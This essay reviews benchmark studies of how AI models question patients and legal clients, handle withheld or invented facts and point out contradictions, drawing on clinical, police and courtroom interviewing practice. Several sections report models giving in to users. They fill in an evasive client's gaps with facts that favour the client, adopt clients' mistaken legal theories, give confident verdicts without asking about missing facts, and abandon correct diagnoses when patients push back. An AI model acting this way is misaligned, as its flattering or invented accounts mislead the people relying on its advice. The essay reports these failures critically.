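A question's wording shouldn't suggest an answer. *Modeling the Conversation with Digital Health Assistants in Adherence Apps* warns that optimistic questions, which assume the patient is well or living healthily, make it harder for the patient to admit otherwise. It recommends neutral wording for software too, because people also tend to give socially acceptable answers to conversational programs. A closed question can be neutral if it makes each answer equally easy to give. The questions in this table are invented.

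| Question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "You don't take anything else, do you?" | It invites a "no" | "What other medicines have you taken in the past week, including any you bought yourself or got from somebody else?" |
| "Are you on anticoagulants?" | The user may not know the word | "Do you take a blood thinner, such as warfarin or apixaban?" |
| "Have you stopped your blood thinner?" | "Stopped" can mean several things | "When did you last take your blood thinner?" |
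| "Did you move out on 3 March or after 10 March?" | Both could be wrong | "What date did you move out?" |

A similar problem affects the last question in a conversation. *Health Literacy and Clear Communication Best Practices for Telemedicine* advises doctors to ask "What questions do you have?" because "Do you have any questions?" often gets a "no" even from people who have questions. By the same reasoning, "What else have you taken?" may work better than "Anything else?", although the Calgary-Cambridge guide uses the latter. The case for changing the wording is not strong, because the telemedicine advice rests on expert opinion and the author's own experience.

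The guide also tells clinicians to explain questions that might seem irrelevant. A user with a sore back may wonder why a model asks about stomach ulcers. The model can say, "I'm asking because ibuprofen can make ulcers bleed," which may also prompt the user to mention something related.

Before giving advice that could do harm, the model should summarise the facts the advice depends on and ask the user to correct any mistakes. The summary should keep the user's own words where their meaning is unclear. It should leave out facts that don't affect the answer, since a user who has to check ten items may miss the one that is wrong. If little is at stake, the summary can go in the same message as the answer.

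A second source is most useful for details that people remember badly, such as the name of a medicine or a date. The model can ask the user to read the label on the box or find the email about returning the keys. It should also ask how old a document is.

The model should stop asking questions when no plausible answer would change its advice, when the user can't find out the answer, or when the user just wants a response. It then has to work with what it knows, and say what it still doesn't know if that matters. The Calgary-Cambridge guide adds a final step called safety-netting, in which the clinician tells the patient what to do if the plan isn't working and when to get help.

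### The ibuprofen example

The ibuprofen user's account already points to the decisive fact, whether they take a blood thinner now, so an open question would add little. But both back pain and bleeding have danger signs, so the model might write:

"Please don't take ibuprofen yet. If you have black stools, new weakness in your legs, numbness between your legs or trouble passing urine, get emergency help now. Otherwise, what is your blood thinner called, and when did you last take it?"

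Both parts of the question concern the same medicine, and the user can answer both in a few words. If they say they took apixaban this morning, the model can stop asking and advise against ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees. It can also suggest asking a pharmacist about another painkiller.

If the user doesn't know the medicine's name, the model can ask them to read it off the box. If there is no box, a pharmacist may be able to look it up, and the advice not to take ibuprofen still applies in the meantime.

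Suppose instead that the user took the last tablet in January, several months ago. If they still bruise easily, the blood thinner is no longer the explanation, which the model could not have worked out from "I've stopped" alone. The model should then advise against ibuprofen until a doctor has looked into the bruising.

If the bruising ended when the tablets did, the model can ask for the remaining facts in one message:

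1. "Have you ever had a stomach ulcer or bleeding in your stomach?"
2. "Do you have kidney or heart disease, have you ever reacted badly to a painkiller, or could you be pregnant?"
3. "What medicines have you taken in the past week, including aspirin and anything you bought without a prescription?"

The second question works here because "yes" to any part means that the user should speak to a pharmacist or doctor first. It would be a poor question in a full medical history, where "yes" wouldn't identify the problem. The third question avoids the word "regular", which may have caused the original contradiction, and it would reveal the daily aspirin that the Stuttgart doctors missed.

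If none of the replies raises a concern, the model can summarise them and answer in the same message: "You last took a blood thinner in January, you've had no ulcers or other conditions that affect this, and you've taken nothing else this week. If that's right, ibuprofen is usually fine for a few days at the dose on the packet." It should add that the user needs to stop taking it and get medical help if they notice black stools or vomit blood, and should see a doctor if the pain gets worse.

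### What doesn't carry over from the clinic

A doctor can examine the patient's back, look at the bruises and order a blood test. The Calgary-Cambridge guide also tells clinicians to notice facial expressions and body language, which might show that a patient is holding something back. A model that has only the user's text can't replace these observations and tests with more questions. Sometimes it should conclude that somebody needs to examine the user.

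By default, a model also has no medical record or pharmacy list to check the account against, and it can't phone a relative. Lindner and colleagues cite a Canadian study in which emergency department records lacked 41.5 percent of the medicines listed in pharmacy records, so even hospital staff can miss a great deal without the right source. A user can paste in a list or a letter, but the model can't independently check whether it is complete.

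The clearest difference is that a user can leave at any moment. The people in the computer studies were in a hospital bed or waiting for a doctor. In Stuttgart, only one patient who started the computer interview didn't finish it, because of severe pain. Those results are weak evidence of how many questions somebody would answer on a phone at home. A clinician can also arrange another appointment, whereas a model usually can't contact a user who has stopped replying. The model should therefore ask the most important question first and include any urgent advice with it.

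## How well models question patients and legal clients

Models do much better when they are given a written medical case than when a person has to describe it to them. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) in which models identified the condition in 94.9 percent of cases on their own, but in 34.5 percent when members of the public used them.

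Those two figures don't show how much of the loss came from facts that users left out. The model could also have misjudged a complete account, or the user could have ignored a correct suggestion. To separate these causes, researchers have replaced the person with a simulated user whose hidden facts they know. They can then check which of those facts the model obtained and change how the user behaves.

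### Patients who withhold, contradict or invent

Luo and colleagues took 85 cases from practical exams in clinical skills. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient, who knew between 8 and 16 relevant facts. Five newer models played the doctor, asking questions for up to 20 turns and then giving a diagnosis. Each doctor went through each case 17 times: once with a cooperative patient, ten times with a patient who showed one difficult behaviour, and six with a patient who showed two. That made 7,225 conversations.

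With cooperative patients, the doctors were right 78.8 percent of the time on average. The table shows how each behaviour changed that figure and how many of the five models had a statistically significant drop.

| Patient's behaviour | Change in mean accuracy (points) | Models with a significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms | −22.4 | 5 |
| Denies findings | −10.3 | 2 |
| Withholds facts | −9.9 | 2 |
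| Dominates the conversation | −8.2 | 1 |
| Is impatient | −6.6 | 1 |
| Partly misunderstands the illness | −5.9 | 1 |
| Occasionally contradicts themselves | −3.1 | 0 |
| Is reluctant to share facts | −2.8 | 0 |
| Speaks vaguely | +0.7 | 0 |
| Rambles incoherently | +2.4 | 0 |

Occasional contradictions lowered accuracy by only 3.1 points. That drop could easily be chance, since rambling patients raised accuracy by almost as much. The experiment scored only the diagnosis, so a model playing the doctor could silently pick one of two conflicting statements and still get full marks if the diagnosis was right. The result therefore doesn't show whether the models noticed the contradictions or mentioned them.

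The experiment also treats occasional contradiction and invention as a mild and a severe form of the same behaviour. This is questionable because people often contradict themselves by accident, and a person who invents symptoms may be consistent. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (2026) introduces a test called CPB-Bench, which labels contradictions and inaccuracies separately in medical conversations, along with self-diagnosis and resistance to advice.

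### Why questions recover missing facts more easily than they correct false ones

A doctor can still learn facts that a patient withholds. In one case, a patient with dizziness at first hid 9 of 15 facts, including how short the attack was and that a change of position had triggered it. The patient would reveal a fact if the doctor asked about it directly, explained why it mattered and offered reassurance.

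Asking more questions of a patient who invents symptoms may only produce more of the same story. The share of true facts the doctors obtained from these patients was only 6 percentage points lower than from cooperative ones. It fell by about 8 points when patients withheld facts, yet accuracy fell more than twice as far when they invented symptoms. The doctors had most of the right information but drew the wrong conclusion because false information came with it.

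The evidence that asking more questions recovers withheld facts is weaker than Luo and colleagues suggest. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 typically took 17 or 18 turns with a cooperative patient, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro took 9 to 11. When patients both withheld facts and dominated the conversation, the first two models lost 12 to 14 points of the true facts and the other two lost 16 to 18. Diagnostic accuracy didn't follow the same pattern. Qwen 3.5 Plus, which took about 12 turns, lost only 5.9 points, half as much as DeepSeek V3.2. A better test would have varied the number of questions the same model asked.

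An invented story may also contain no contradiction for a model to notice. In another case, the patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic medicines that causes fever, stiffness and confusion. The patient invented a pounding headache and a sore neck. Together with fever, these symptoms suggest meningitis, which four of the five doctors diagnosed. The story conflicted only with the patient's real condition, which the doctors could learn about only through the patient.

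Claude Opus 4.6 got this case right because it asked about medicines and learned that the patient took haloperidol, an antipsychotic. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 never asked. So questions can help against a false story if they reveal a true fact that the story doesn't explain. A routine question about medicines is a good one to ask because it doesn't depend on what the doctor already suspects. More questions about the headache would probably have made meningitis look more likely.

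The dizziness case shows that a contradiction can be useful because it gives doctors a chance to discover a mistake. In the script for inventing symptoms, the patient said that the attack lasted 10 to 15 minutes and later agreed that it was closer to three. All five doctors still recognised a harmless inner-ear problem, as they did when the patient only withheld facts. But when the patient both invented symptoms and withheld facts, the patient never corrected the duration to three minutes, and four doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply.

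Qwen 3.5 Plus was the exception, asking whether the dizziness had started right after a change in head position, such as rolling over in bed. It then confirmed the diagnosis with a head-movement test, which a model couldn't perform on a real patient through text alone.

Luo and colleagues checked whether such combinations are generally worse than the separate effects would predict. If two behaviours *A* and *B* act independently, the expected accuracy when a patient shows both is

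accuracy with *A* × accuracy with *B* ÷ accuracy with a cooperative patient.

For inventing and withholding, the expected figure is 56.5 × 68.9 ÷ 78.8, or about 49 percent, but the doctors reached 40 percent. For denying and withholding, the expected and actual figures were both about 60 percent. The doctors did worse than expected on all three combinations that included invented symptoms, but not clearly worse on any of the other three. A likely reason is that withholding removes true facts that would have cast doubt on the false ones.

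Invention reduced accuracy about 2.3 times as much as withholding did, but withholding does more harm overall in everyday use if it is more than 2.3 times as common. It may well be, since most of the patients surveyed by Levy and colleagues had withheld something from a clinician at some time, whereas the ibuprofen user has no obvious reason to invent a symptom.

### Which questions models ask

A model can ask many questions without learning much. *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in psychiatric interviews with 345 simulated patients, covering 23 disorders. Each patient opens with one symptom and reveals another fact only when a question targets it. When the model made a diagnosis, right or wrong, the researchers measured how much of the evidence required for that diagnosis it had gathered. The table gives the results when GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient.

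| Model playing the doctor | Average turns | Required evidence gathered | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 7.3 | 67% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.4 | 69% | 76% |
| Qwen3 235B | 11.5 | 58% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.1 | 73% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4 | 63% | 41% |

Even the most thorough model made its diagnosis with more than a quarter of the required evidence missing. Llama 3.3 70B used almost all of its 20 turns and still gathered less than Gemini 3.8 Flash did in seven. It also had the lowest score for asking questions that would distinguish between the disorders it was considering or check a requirement for one of them. GPT-5.4 took twice as many turns as Gemini 3.8 Flash and gathered 6 points more evidence, but its diagnoses were only slightly better.

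Long interviews may also lead models to make more harmful statements. *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 families of models in online consultations with simulated patients who raise worries, add facts and correct earlier statements. The models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but they also made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. The questions may not be the cause, since longer replies contain more claims that can be wrong.

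### What legal clients leave out

Legal clients have a similar difficulty to patients, because they often don't know which facts will matter in court. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. They gave the undergraduates two minutes to read the facts of a real Chinese civil case, then took the text away and asked them to write to a legal assistant as the plaintiff. In each of the 50 cases, experts had marked two details that the outcome depended on.

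Law students included 86.6 percent of these details. Students without legal training included 68.1 percent, although their messages were nearly as long. They left out at least one of the two details in 44 percent of their messages, compared with 21 percent for law students.

The task partly tested memory. Real plaintiffs may leave out less than the students did, because they lived through the dispute and can look at the contract, or more, because they may want to hide facts that hurt their case. The difference between the two groups is more informative than either figure, since both had the same two minutes. It suggests that knowing the law helps people pick out what matters, which a tenant writing to a model usually can't do.

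The researchers then gave messages with missing details to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5. In only 4 to 7 percent of replies, the models explicitly told the user that information was missing. They predicted the verdict anyway in 34 to 41 percent of replies.

One user had taken a neighbour's sheep after it ate their crops. The police mediated, and the two signed a document that the user thought had settled the matter. Days later, the neighbour took 500 bundles of the user's cornstalks. The case depended on whether the document had given the neighbour the cornstalks. Kimi-K2.5 didn't ask about the document's terms and told the user that they could "absolutely sue" for the full loss.

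The figure of 4 to 7 percent understates how well the models did, because in another 27 to 35 percent of replies they gave what amounts to a conditional answer. For example, when a boss who owed a worker wages claimed that a foreman had done the hiring, the reply gave separate advice for each possibility. If those replies count as disclosing the gap, the models disclosed it in roughly 32 to 41 percent of cases. The other replies gave general advice that ignored the missing detail.

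### How much questioning recovers in legal cases

For the main test, Zhang, Li and colleagues turned 432 court judgments into pairs of conversations between a client and a lawyer. One conversation in each pair contains all the important facts, and the other lacks some that the verdict depends on. The researchers told ten models to ask a question if something essential was missing and to predict the verdict otherwise.

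Claude Opus 5 was the best at telling complete conversations from incomplete ones. It recognised 84 percent of the incomplete conversations but wrongly treated 39 percent of the complete ones as incomplete. Some of this over-asking probably comes from the instruction to look for gaps, as in the experiments by He and colleagues.

A model may know that something is missing and still not ask a useful question. When the researchers told the models that a key fact was missing and that they had to ask about it, in 26 percent of cases Claude Opus 5 failed to produce a suitable question in two attempts. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialised in Chinese law, was better than all five open general models at telling complete and incomplete conversations apart, but worse than most of them at asking about what was missing. The leading models had the most trouble with questions about amounts of money, perhaps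 because the relevant figures are scattered across the account. The figures in a dispute over deductions from a deposit could easily be scattered in the same way.

The researchers also measured how closely the models' predictions matched the court's verdicts. In the scores below, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means a perfect match. Confusing a successful claim with a dismissed one lowers the score most.

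| What the model had to work with | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete account, no questions | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Answers to questions that missed the point | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Answers to its own questions | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| The same, but the user is vague at first | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| The same, but the user corrects an earlier answer | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
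| Answers that supplied the missing facts | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Complete account | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Asking questions helped, but it only partly made up for the missing facts. Claude Opus 5 closed 40 percent of the gap in performance between incomplete and complete accounts, and the average across all ten models was about 25 percent. Two models did slightly worse with questions than without.

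All three models did worse after asking questions that missed the point than after asking none. The researchers produced these conversations by showing the model the missing facts and telling it to avoid them in its questions, so they don't show how often this happens naturally. They do suggest that useless questions can hurt a model's performance as well as waste the user's time. The extra answers may distract the model or make a thin account look complete.

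The closest this test comes to a contradiction is a user who gives an incomplete or mistaken answer, then corrects it in the next turn without being prompted. With these users, GPT-5.6 Sol did barely better than if it had asked nothing, perhaps partly because it had only three rounds of questions and the correction took up one of them. But these corrections were about as clear as they could be, and a tenant who gives two different dates for the same event without noticing won't offer a correction.

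*PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests which questions a model asks separately from what it does with the answers. Its consultation task has 60 client messages that are vague, emotional or missing something important. For instance, a client may say they were "defrauded" when what happened doesn't meet the legal definition of fraud. Experts listed the facts a lawyer would have to ask about, and models earned points for asking about them. GPT-5.2 scored highest of 24 models with 80 percent, and GPT-4o scored 48 percent. Models often missed how events were connected or that a key fact needed supporting evidence.

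The model gets no replies from a client in this test, which probably makes it easier. In *DLawBench*, described next, GPT-5.2 held a conversation of up to ten turns and asked only 61 percent of the questions that experts wanted in the Chinese cases. The two tests use different cases and expert question lists, so the drop may not be entirely due to the conversation.

### When a model adopts the client's theory

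Clients often bring an explanation of their case along with the facts, and the explanation may be wrong. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle this. For each of 461 Chinese and American cases, legal experts wrote one version of the facts as the client believes them and another as the court found them. The model interviews a simulated client, who answers from the first version, and then writes a legal memo. Other models score the memo against the second version.

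In one case, a worker signed a settlement for 4,000 yuan on the day he left hospital after an accident at work. He believed the agreement was invalid because the factory had pressured him. The court cancelled it for other reasons. He had signed before anyone assessed his disability, without knowing that the factory had already applied to have the injury recognised, and for far less than the law provided. A model that only helped him argue that he was pressured would have pursued the weaker argument.

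GPT-5.5 did best of the 26 models, but it asked only 58 percent of the questions the experts considered necessary. Its memos covered 84 percent of the facts but handled only 58 percent of them correctly, and they dealt with 54 percent of the legal issues on the experts' lists.

Zhang, Shi and colleagues analyse two failures in detail. The first concerns an employee who claimed that their year-end bonus was too low because the employer had treated them as an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager. Claude Opus 4.6 asked sensible questions about the contract, the job change and the salary records. Its memo covered 95 percent of the facts, and the conversation supported every claim in it, but the memo scored zero on the legal issues.

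The model had accepted the client's view that the case was about unpaid wages. It spent much of the memo on time limits and preserving evidence, and it treated a figure on a pay slip as strong evidence that the employer owed the money. But it hadn't established that anyone had promised the bonus, that the amount depended on the job title, or that the same company was the employer throughout. The employee would have gone to court with a well-organised claim that was likely to fail.

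In the second case, parents complained about an online post that accused them of abusing their child. The client gave short, evasive answers about whether the photo hid the child's face, whether the post included real names and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi-K2.6 filled these gaps in the client's favour. Its memo described a recognisable photo and a real name, treated the accusation as false, and recommended demanding an apology and damages. It should have listed the three points as unknown, because the answers could have defeated the claim.

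Only the second memo contained invented facts. The first matched everything the client had said, so checking it against the conversation would not have caught its mistake. The same could happen if the tenant writes that the landlord has "no right" to keep the deposit. A model can produce a convincing letter on that basis without asking what deductions the landlord has listed.

The researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. They may be right, but the scores don't prove it. Lack of legal skill is a serious alternative explanation. A model might follow the client's theory because it doesn't know a better one, and the models in *LexPilot* were far from matching the courts even with complete accounts. A fairer test would be to give the same model the same facts from a neutral person and check whether it still chose the client's route. The two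 cases were also chosen because they show the problem clearly, so they don't show how common it is.

### What medicine and law have in common

The most serious failure in both fields is accepting a coherent but false account. The patient with the invented headache was deceiving the doctor, while the employee sincerely believed in the bonus. In both cases a model receives much the same input, a story with no contradiction to prompt a question. A routine question about something outside the story helped in the medical case, and the equivalent for the employee would have been to ask where the bonus was promised.

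A second shared failure is stopping too early or asking about the wrong things. In both fields, some models asked many questions but gathered little information. Psychiatric interviews ended with a quarter or more of the required evidence missing, and legal models often failed to uncover the fact that determined the verdict.

Models also did worse with patients who withheld facts and with legal clients who were withdrawn or deferred to the lawyer. These people may be among those who most need someone to ask the right question.

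Patients who dominated the conversation lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, but legal clients who challenged the lawyer had little effect. The difference probably reflects how the researchers wrote the characters more than any contrast between medicine and law. The dominant patient deflects questions, so the doctor learns less, whereas the combative client argues but still supplies information.

Other findings also depend on the simulated user. Luo and colleagues found that questions recover withheld facts, partly because they had told their simulated patient to reveal those facts to a doctor who asked well. A real patient who is embarrassed about a medicine might never mention it. The simulated legal clients in *LexPilot* were normally even more helpful, since they were told to answer every relevant question accurately.

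Results also depend on which model plays the user. Before their experiment, Luo and colleagues gave four models a script with nine difficult behaviours. Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine, while GPT-5.1 carried out only two and otherwise behaved like a slightly reserved but cooperative patient. With GPT-5.1 as the patient, the doctor models would probably have looked much more robust. Shin and colleagues ran their interviews twice. As the doctor, GPT-5.4 took an average of 15.1 turns when GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient and 10.6 when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. They also changed the scoring model between runs, but the doctor never saw the scores, so that change can't explain the shorter interviews.

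In nearly all of these tests, the model had instructions to act as a doctor or lawyer and gather information before answering, so the tests measure how well a model can interview someone when that is its job. The tenant and the ibuprofen user simply ask for help. The replies to the cornstalk owner and similar users suggest that a model may answer such requests without asking anything.

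## Pointing out a contradiction to the user

Telling users that two of their statements conflict is more delicate than asking for a missing fact, because it can sound like an accusation. A user who feels accused may defend one statement without checking either, or give whatever answer ends the conversation fastest. A well-worded message makes it easy for the user to reply "I got that wrong" or "that's not what I meant".

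### Wording the flag

The model can put the two statements next to each other in the user's own words, explain why the difference matters, mention that there may be an ordinary explanation, and ask one question about the decisive fact. In the ibuprofen example, it might write:

"It's safest not to take ibuprofen yet, because taking it with a blood thinner can cause serious bleeding. You wrote, 'I don't take any regular medicines,' and later, 'My blood thinner makes me bruise so easily.' Both may be right, for instance if you've stopped taking it or don't count it as a regular medicine. When did you last take the blood thinner?"

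The first sentence protects a user who stops reading there, and the quotation keeps the word "regular". The question also works if neither suggested explanation is right, because the user can answer "this morning", "in January" or "never, I meant my fish oil".

For the tenant, the model can do most of the work before raising the problem:

"I've written the letter and left the moving date blank. You wrote that you moved out on 3 March, but also that the landlord inspected the flat on 10 March while you still lived there. One date could be a slip, or you may have moved out in stages. The deadline for returning your deposit may depend on the moving date, and the landlord may have a record of the inspection. What date did you leave for good?"

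If the tenant answers "3 March", the remark about still living there on 10 March is wrong. The model should leave it out of the letter and tell the tenant why.

These versions are worse:

| Poor wording | Problem |
|---|---|
| "You said you take no medicines, but now you say you're on a blood thinner. Which is it?" | It drops the word "regular", which exaggerates the conflict, and it assumes that one statement is false |
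| "Why didn't you mention the blood thinner before?" | It asks for an excuse, and the answer won't show whether the user takes one now |
| "I take it you've stopped the blood thinner?" | It suggests the answer that would make ibuprofen seem safe |
| "Some of your details are inconsistent. Could you clarify?" | The user has to find the conflict |
| "Your dates don't add up. Are you sure about 3 March?" | It casts doubt on only one date, and a nervous tenant may give up a correct one |
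| "Did you move out on 3 March, when was the inspection, and do you have proof?" | A tenant who replies "yes" could be answering the first question or the last |

If the model suggests innocent explanations for a contradiction, the user may accept one that is wrong. New Zealand Police's *Investigative interviewing doctrine* tells officers never to ask questions like "Did it happen on Monday or Tuesday?", because people may pick one of the options even when they know neither is right. A user who wants to be helpful might likewise accept "you've stopped taking it". The model can reduce this risk by mentioning at least two explanations and then asking about the fact itself, not which explanation is correct. If a wrong answer would be dangerous and the user seems eager to agree, it is safer to leave out the explanations and write only "I may have misunderstood."

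### Police interviews, courtrooms and counselling

New Zealand's police interviewing doctrine follows PEACE, a method that British police and academics developed in the early 1990s to replace the pursuit of confessions. The letters stand for planning and preparation, engage and explain, account, closure, and evaluation. Challenging a person about inconsistencies is part of the account stage, and New Zealand Police define a challenge as seeking an explanation for them.

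*Investigative interviewing*, from the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime, describes letting people tell their story without interruption, as in medical history-taking, before the interviewer presents any contradictions. A model can likewise wait to mention the tenant's dates if the tenant is clearly still telling the story. It shouldn't wait in the ibuprofen example, because the user might take a tablet in the meantime.

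The UN's manual on investigative interviewing (2024) tells interviewers to work out innocent explanations before the interview. In its example, a patrol officer sees a stranger carrying a television out of a house. The man may be a thief, but he may also have just moved in, have bought the television, or be taking it for repair. A model can list possible explanations in the same way before it points out a contradiction. If it can think of only one, its question will probably steer the user towards that explanation.

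New Zealand Police also recommend summarising what people have told them. With witnesses, officers use the person's own words and ask for corrections. When interviewing suspects on video, they also use summaries to "lock the suspect into their account". A model should summarise only to invite corrections, since it gains nothing from holding the tenant to a mistaken date.

American courts have a rule for confronting a witness with a contradiction. Under Rule 613(b) in U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a witness must normally get a chance to "explain or deny the statement" before a lawyer uses outside evidence, such as a recording or another witness, to prove that they once told a different story. Until December 2024, the lawyer could present the evidence first and let the witness respond later.

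The committee note in *Rule 613. Witness's Prior Statement* explains that a witness may freely admit the inconsistency, which can make the outside evidence unnecessary. Judges can still delay or waive the witness's chance to respond, for example if the earlier statement came to light only after the witness testified. North Dakota Courts adopted the same sequence from March 2026. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) has since amended a hearsay rule, effective 1 December 2026, but did not change Rule 613.

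Both parts of "explain or deny" are useful to a model. The ibuprofen user may explain that they stopped taking the medicine last winter, or deny the statement because it came from a friend's message they had pasted in. Rule 613(a) lets a lawyer question a witness about an earlier statement without showing it to them, which can help expose a liar. A model should be more open than the rule requires and show the user both statements, because the purpose is to get an accurate answer.

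Motivational interviewing is a counselling method that the psychologist William Miller first described for problem drinkers and later developed with Stephen Rollnick. It deals with a different kind of discrepancy, between what people want and what they do. A counsellor might say, "You enjoy a drink after work, and you want more energy for your children." The counsellor usually joins the two sides with "and", because "but" can sound like a rebuttal, then lets the person respond.

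That wording works well for pointing out a contradiction, but the counsellor's aim is less suitable, because motivational interviewing tries to move people towards a particular change, such as drinking less. A model that points out the tenant's two dates shouldn't favour either of them.

### How the style of questioning affects answers

New Zealand Police describe an experiment in which a Scandinavian psychologist gave interviewers the same training, except that some learned a formal style and others a personal one. People told the interviewers with the personal style more, and their information was more accurate and relevant. These interviewees were also less suggestible and more willing to defend their own views. This supports a friendly tone, but the police doctrine gives no figures, and a formal interviewer isn't necessarily an accusing one.

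Accusation can also bias the interviewer. The UN manual warns that interviewers who set out to get a confession tend to read ambiguous information as a sign of guilt. Similarly, a model that has already decided the tenant is exaggerating might treat an ordinary correction as further evidence of exaggeration.

In *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory for the truth*, Dianiska and Meissner (2023) tested how an interviewer's technique affects later consistency. Students did a scavenger hunt in two areas of a university campus. Some were then interviewed, and told the truth about one area but invented a visit to a third. After they gave an open-ended account, the interviewer either asked three follow-up questions about details they had mentioned (a structured interview) or asked them to tell the story again in reverse order. Other students had no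 first interview. A week later, everyone gave another account.

The structured interview produced more detailed first accounts, but students then left out more of those details the second time. True accounts were more consistent and detailed than false ones. The pandemic ended the experiment early, so the analysis included 99 students instead of the planned 144. None of the interviews was accusatory, so the study can't show whether accusations make people disclose less.

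The more detail a model draws out of a user by asking questions, the more the user may leave out when telling the story again. The model should flag a later statement that conflicts with an earlier one, but it has no reason to flag a detail just because the user didn't repeat it.

Dianiska and Meissner also point out that innocent people can attract suspicion by correcting a mistaken alibi. Users may stop offering corrections if a model treats one as suspicious. When a tenant changes a date, "Thanks, I'll use the 11th" is enough. All of this evidence comes from people interviewing people, and users may be less sensitive to suspicion from a machine.

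### Distressed and less fluent users

Pointing out a contradiction, even politely, can feel like disbelief to someone who has struggled to be believed. CTI (2024), an initiative against torture, says that investigators of sexual crimes hold misconceptions about gaps and inconsistencies in memory, and recommends exploring complainants' accounts tactfully. Clearing up a contradiction also requires such people to recall events precisely, which trauma can make harder.

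A model should flag only contradictions that affect its answer. Suppose a user who was assaulted last night gives two different times for the attack and asks where to get medical help. The model should tell them where to go and not mention the discrepancy. If the user later asks for help with a statement to the police, the discrepancy matters, and the model could write, "You've given 9 pm and 11 pm. It's fine to write that you aren't sure. What would you like the statement to say about the time?"

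A user with limited English may seem to contradict themselves because of a wrong tense or a missing word. "I take the tablets until January" could mean they stopped in January or will stop next January. Quoting the sentence back with a complicated question may add to the confusion. New Zealand Police advise against negative phrasing, such as "You're not employed, are you?", because an unemployed person could correctly answer either "yes" or "no". "Did you take a tablet today?" is easier to answer, and the model can ask it in the user's first language.

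A contradiction can still hurt these users if the model doesn't mention it. If the model writes the letter with one of the tenant's conflicting dates, the landlord may point out the conflict in front of a judge, with an interest in making the tenant look dishonest. In the ibuprofen case, the first sign of the mistake could be bleeding. Users who are distressed or less fluent are also probably less likely to notice a wrong assumption in a long reply.

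The objection would be stronger if models challenged users all the time, but in the earlier experiments they left many contradictions unmentioned unless someone told them to look. For now, the larger risk is that models will fail to mention contradictions that matter. When they do point one out, careful wording can make it much less unpleasant for the user.

### When the user insists

Some users will object when the model points out a contradiction, or will repeat what they wrote. The model then has to decide whether the user has given it a reason to change its answer. Two studies from 2026 show that models often change medical answers without such a reason.

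Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, rewrote 1,391 medical cases as patients' descriptions of their own symptoms and gave them to nine models. Each model listed its five most likely diagnoses, then revised the list after each of three objections from a simulated patient. The patient never added a symptom or any other clinical fact, so new evidence couldn't explain a change.

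In the results below, the patient's own diagnosis was always wrong, but it ranged in plausibility from a close alternative to the correct diagnosis, through an unrelated disease, to an invented one such as "Avernex syndrome". Overall, models made the patient's diagnosis their first choice in 23.2 percent of conversations and switched to a third diagnosis in another 19.5 percent. When the patient proposed a close alternative, models adopted it 32.1 percent of the time. Gemma 3 27B adopted invented diseases in half of its conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna in 2.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 5 in none.

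The results depended heavily on how the patient argued. Patients who described their case as rare and complained that doctors had dismissed them persuaded the model in 43.0 percent of conversations. When patients expressed mild doubt, even without naming any disease, the model changed its first choice 65.0 percent of the time. In the control condition, where patients asked a follow-up question without objecting, most models changed their first choice far less often.

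Even when Llama 3.1 8B had given its first choice the highest confidence rating, it abandoned that choice in 93.5 percent of conversations with a mildly doubtful patient. MedGemma 27B, which has extra medical training, did so in 26.7 percent, compared with 1.9 percent when the patient didn't object.

A changed diagnosis isn't always a mistake, because some cases were so hard that many first answers were probably wrong. The loss of accuracy on the easier exam cases is a better measure of how often models abandoned correct diagnoses. When the patient proposed a close alternative, accuracy on these cases fell by 11 to 32 percentage points, with Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each losing about 12. The models ran with extended reasoning off, so results may differ with it on.

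Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLMs Give In*, ran 1.2 million trials with five open-weight models (ones anyone can download) and 500 medical questions. In half the trials, the user's first message included a false claim. In the other half, the model answered first and the user then made the claim. The researchers counted these later-claim trials only if the model's first answer was correct.

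Models endorsed the false claim in 2.53 percent of trials when it came at the start and 6.99 percent when it came as a challenge. Invented evidence had opposite effects in the two situations:

| Support for the false claim | Gave in, claim in first message | Gave in, claim after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99% | 8.69% |
| One invented source | 2.53% | 6.63% |
| Several invented sources | 3.08% | 5.67% |

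One possible reason is that a model has to answer the question and judge the source at the same time when both arrive in the first message, but can concentrate on checking the source if it comes later. Ping and colleagues could read some of the models' reasoning, and a larger share of it dealt with the user's claim and evidence when the source came later.

Claimed expertise also made models give in more often. After answering correctly, they gave in to 9.01 percent of challenges from users claiming to be physicians and 5.05 percent of those from laypeople. Putting the verified answer in the model's instructions helped only a little at this stage, lowering the overall rate from 7.80 to 6.30 percent.

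When more than 40 percent of a model's reasoning was about its own earlier answer, it gave in especially often, in about 77 percent of trials. This doesn't prove that re-examining an answer causes a model to give in, because a model already moving towards agreement may write more about its earlier answer as a result.

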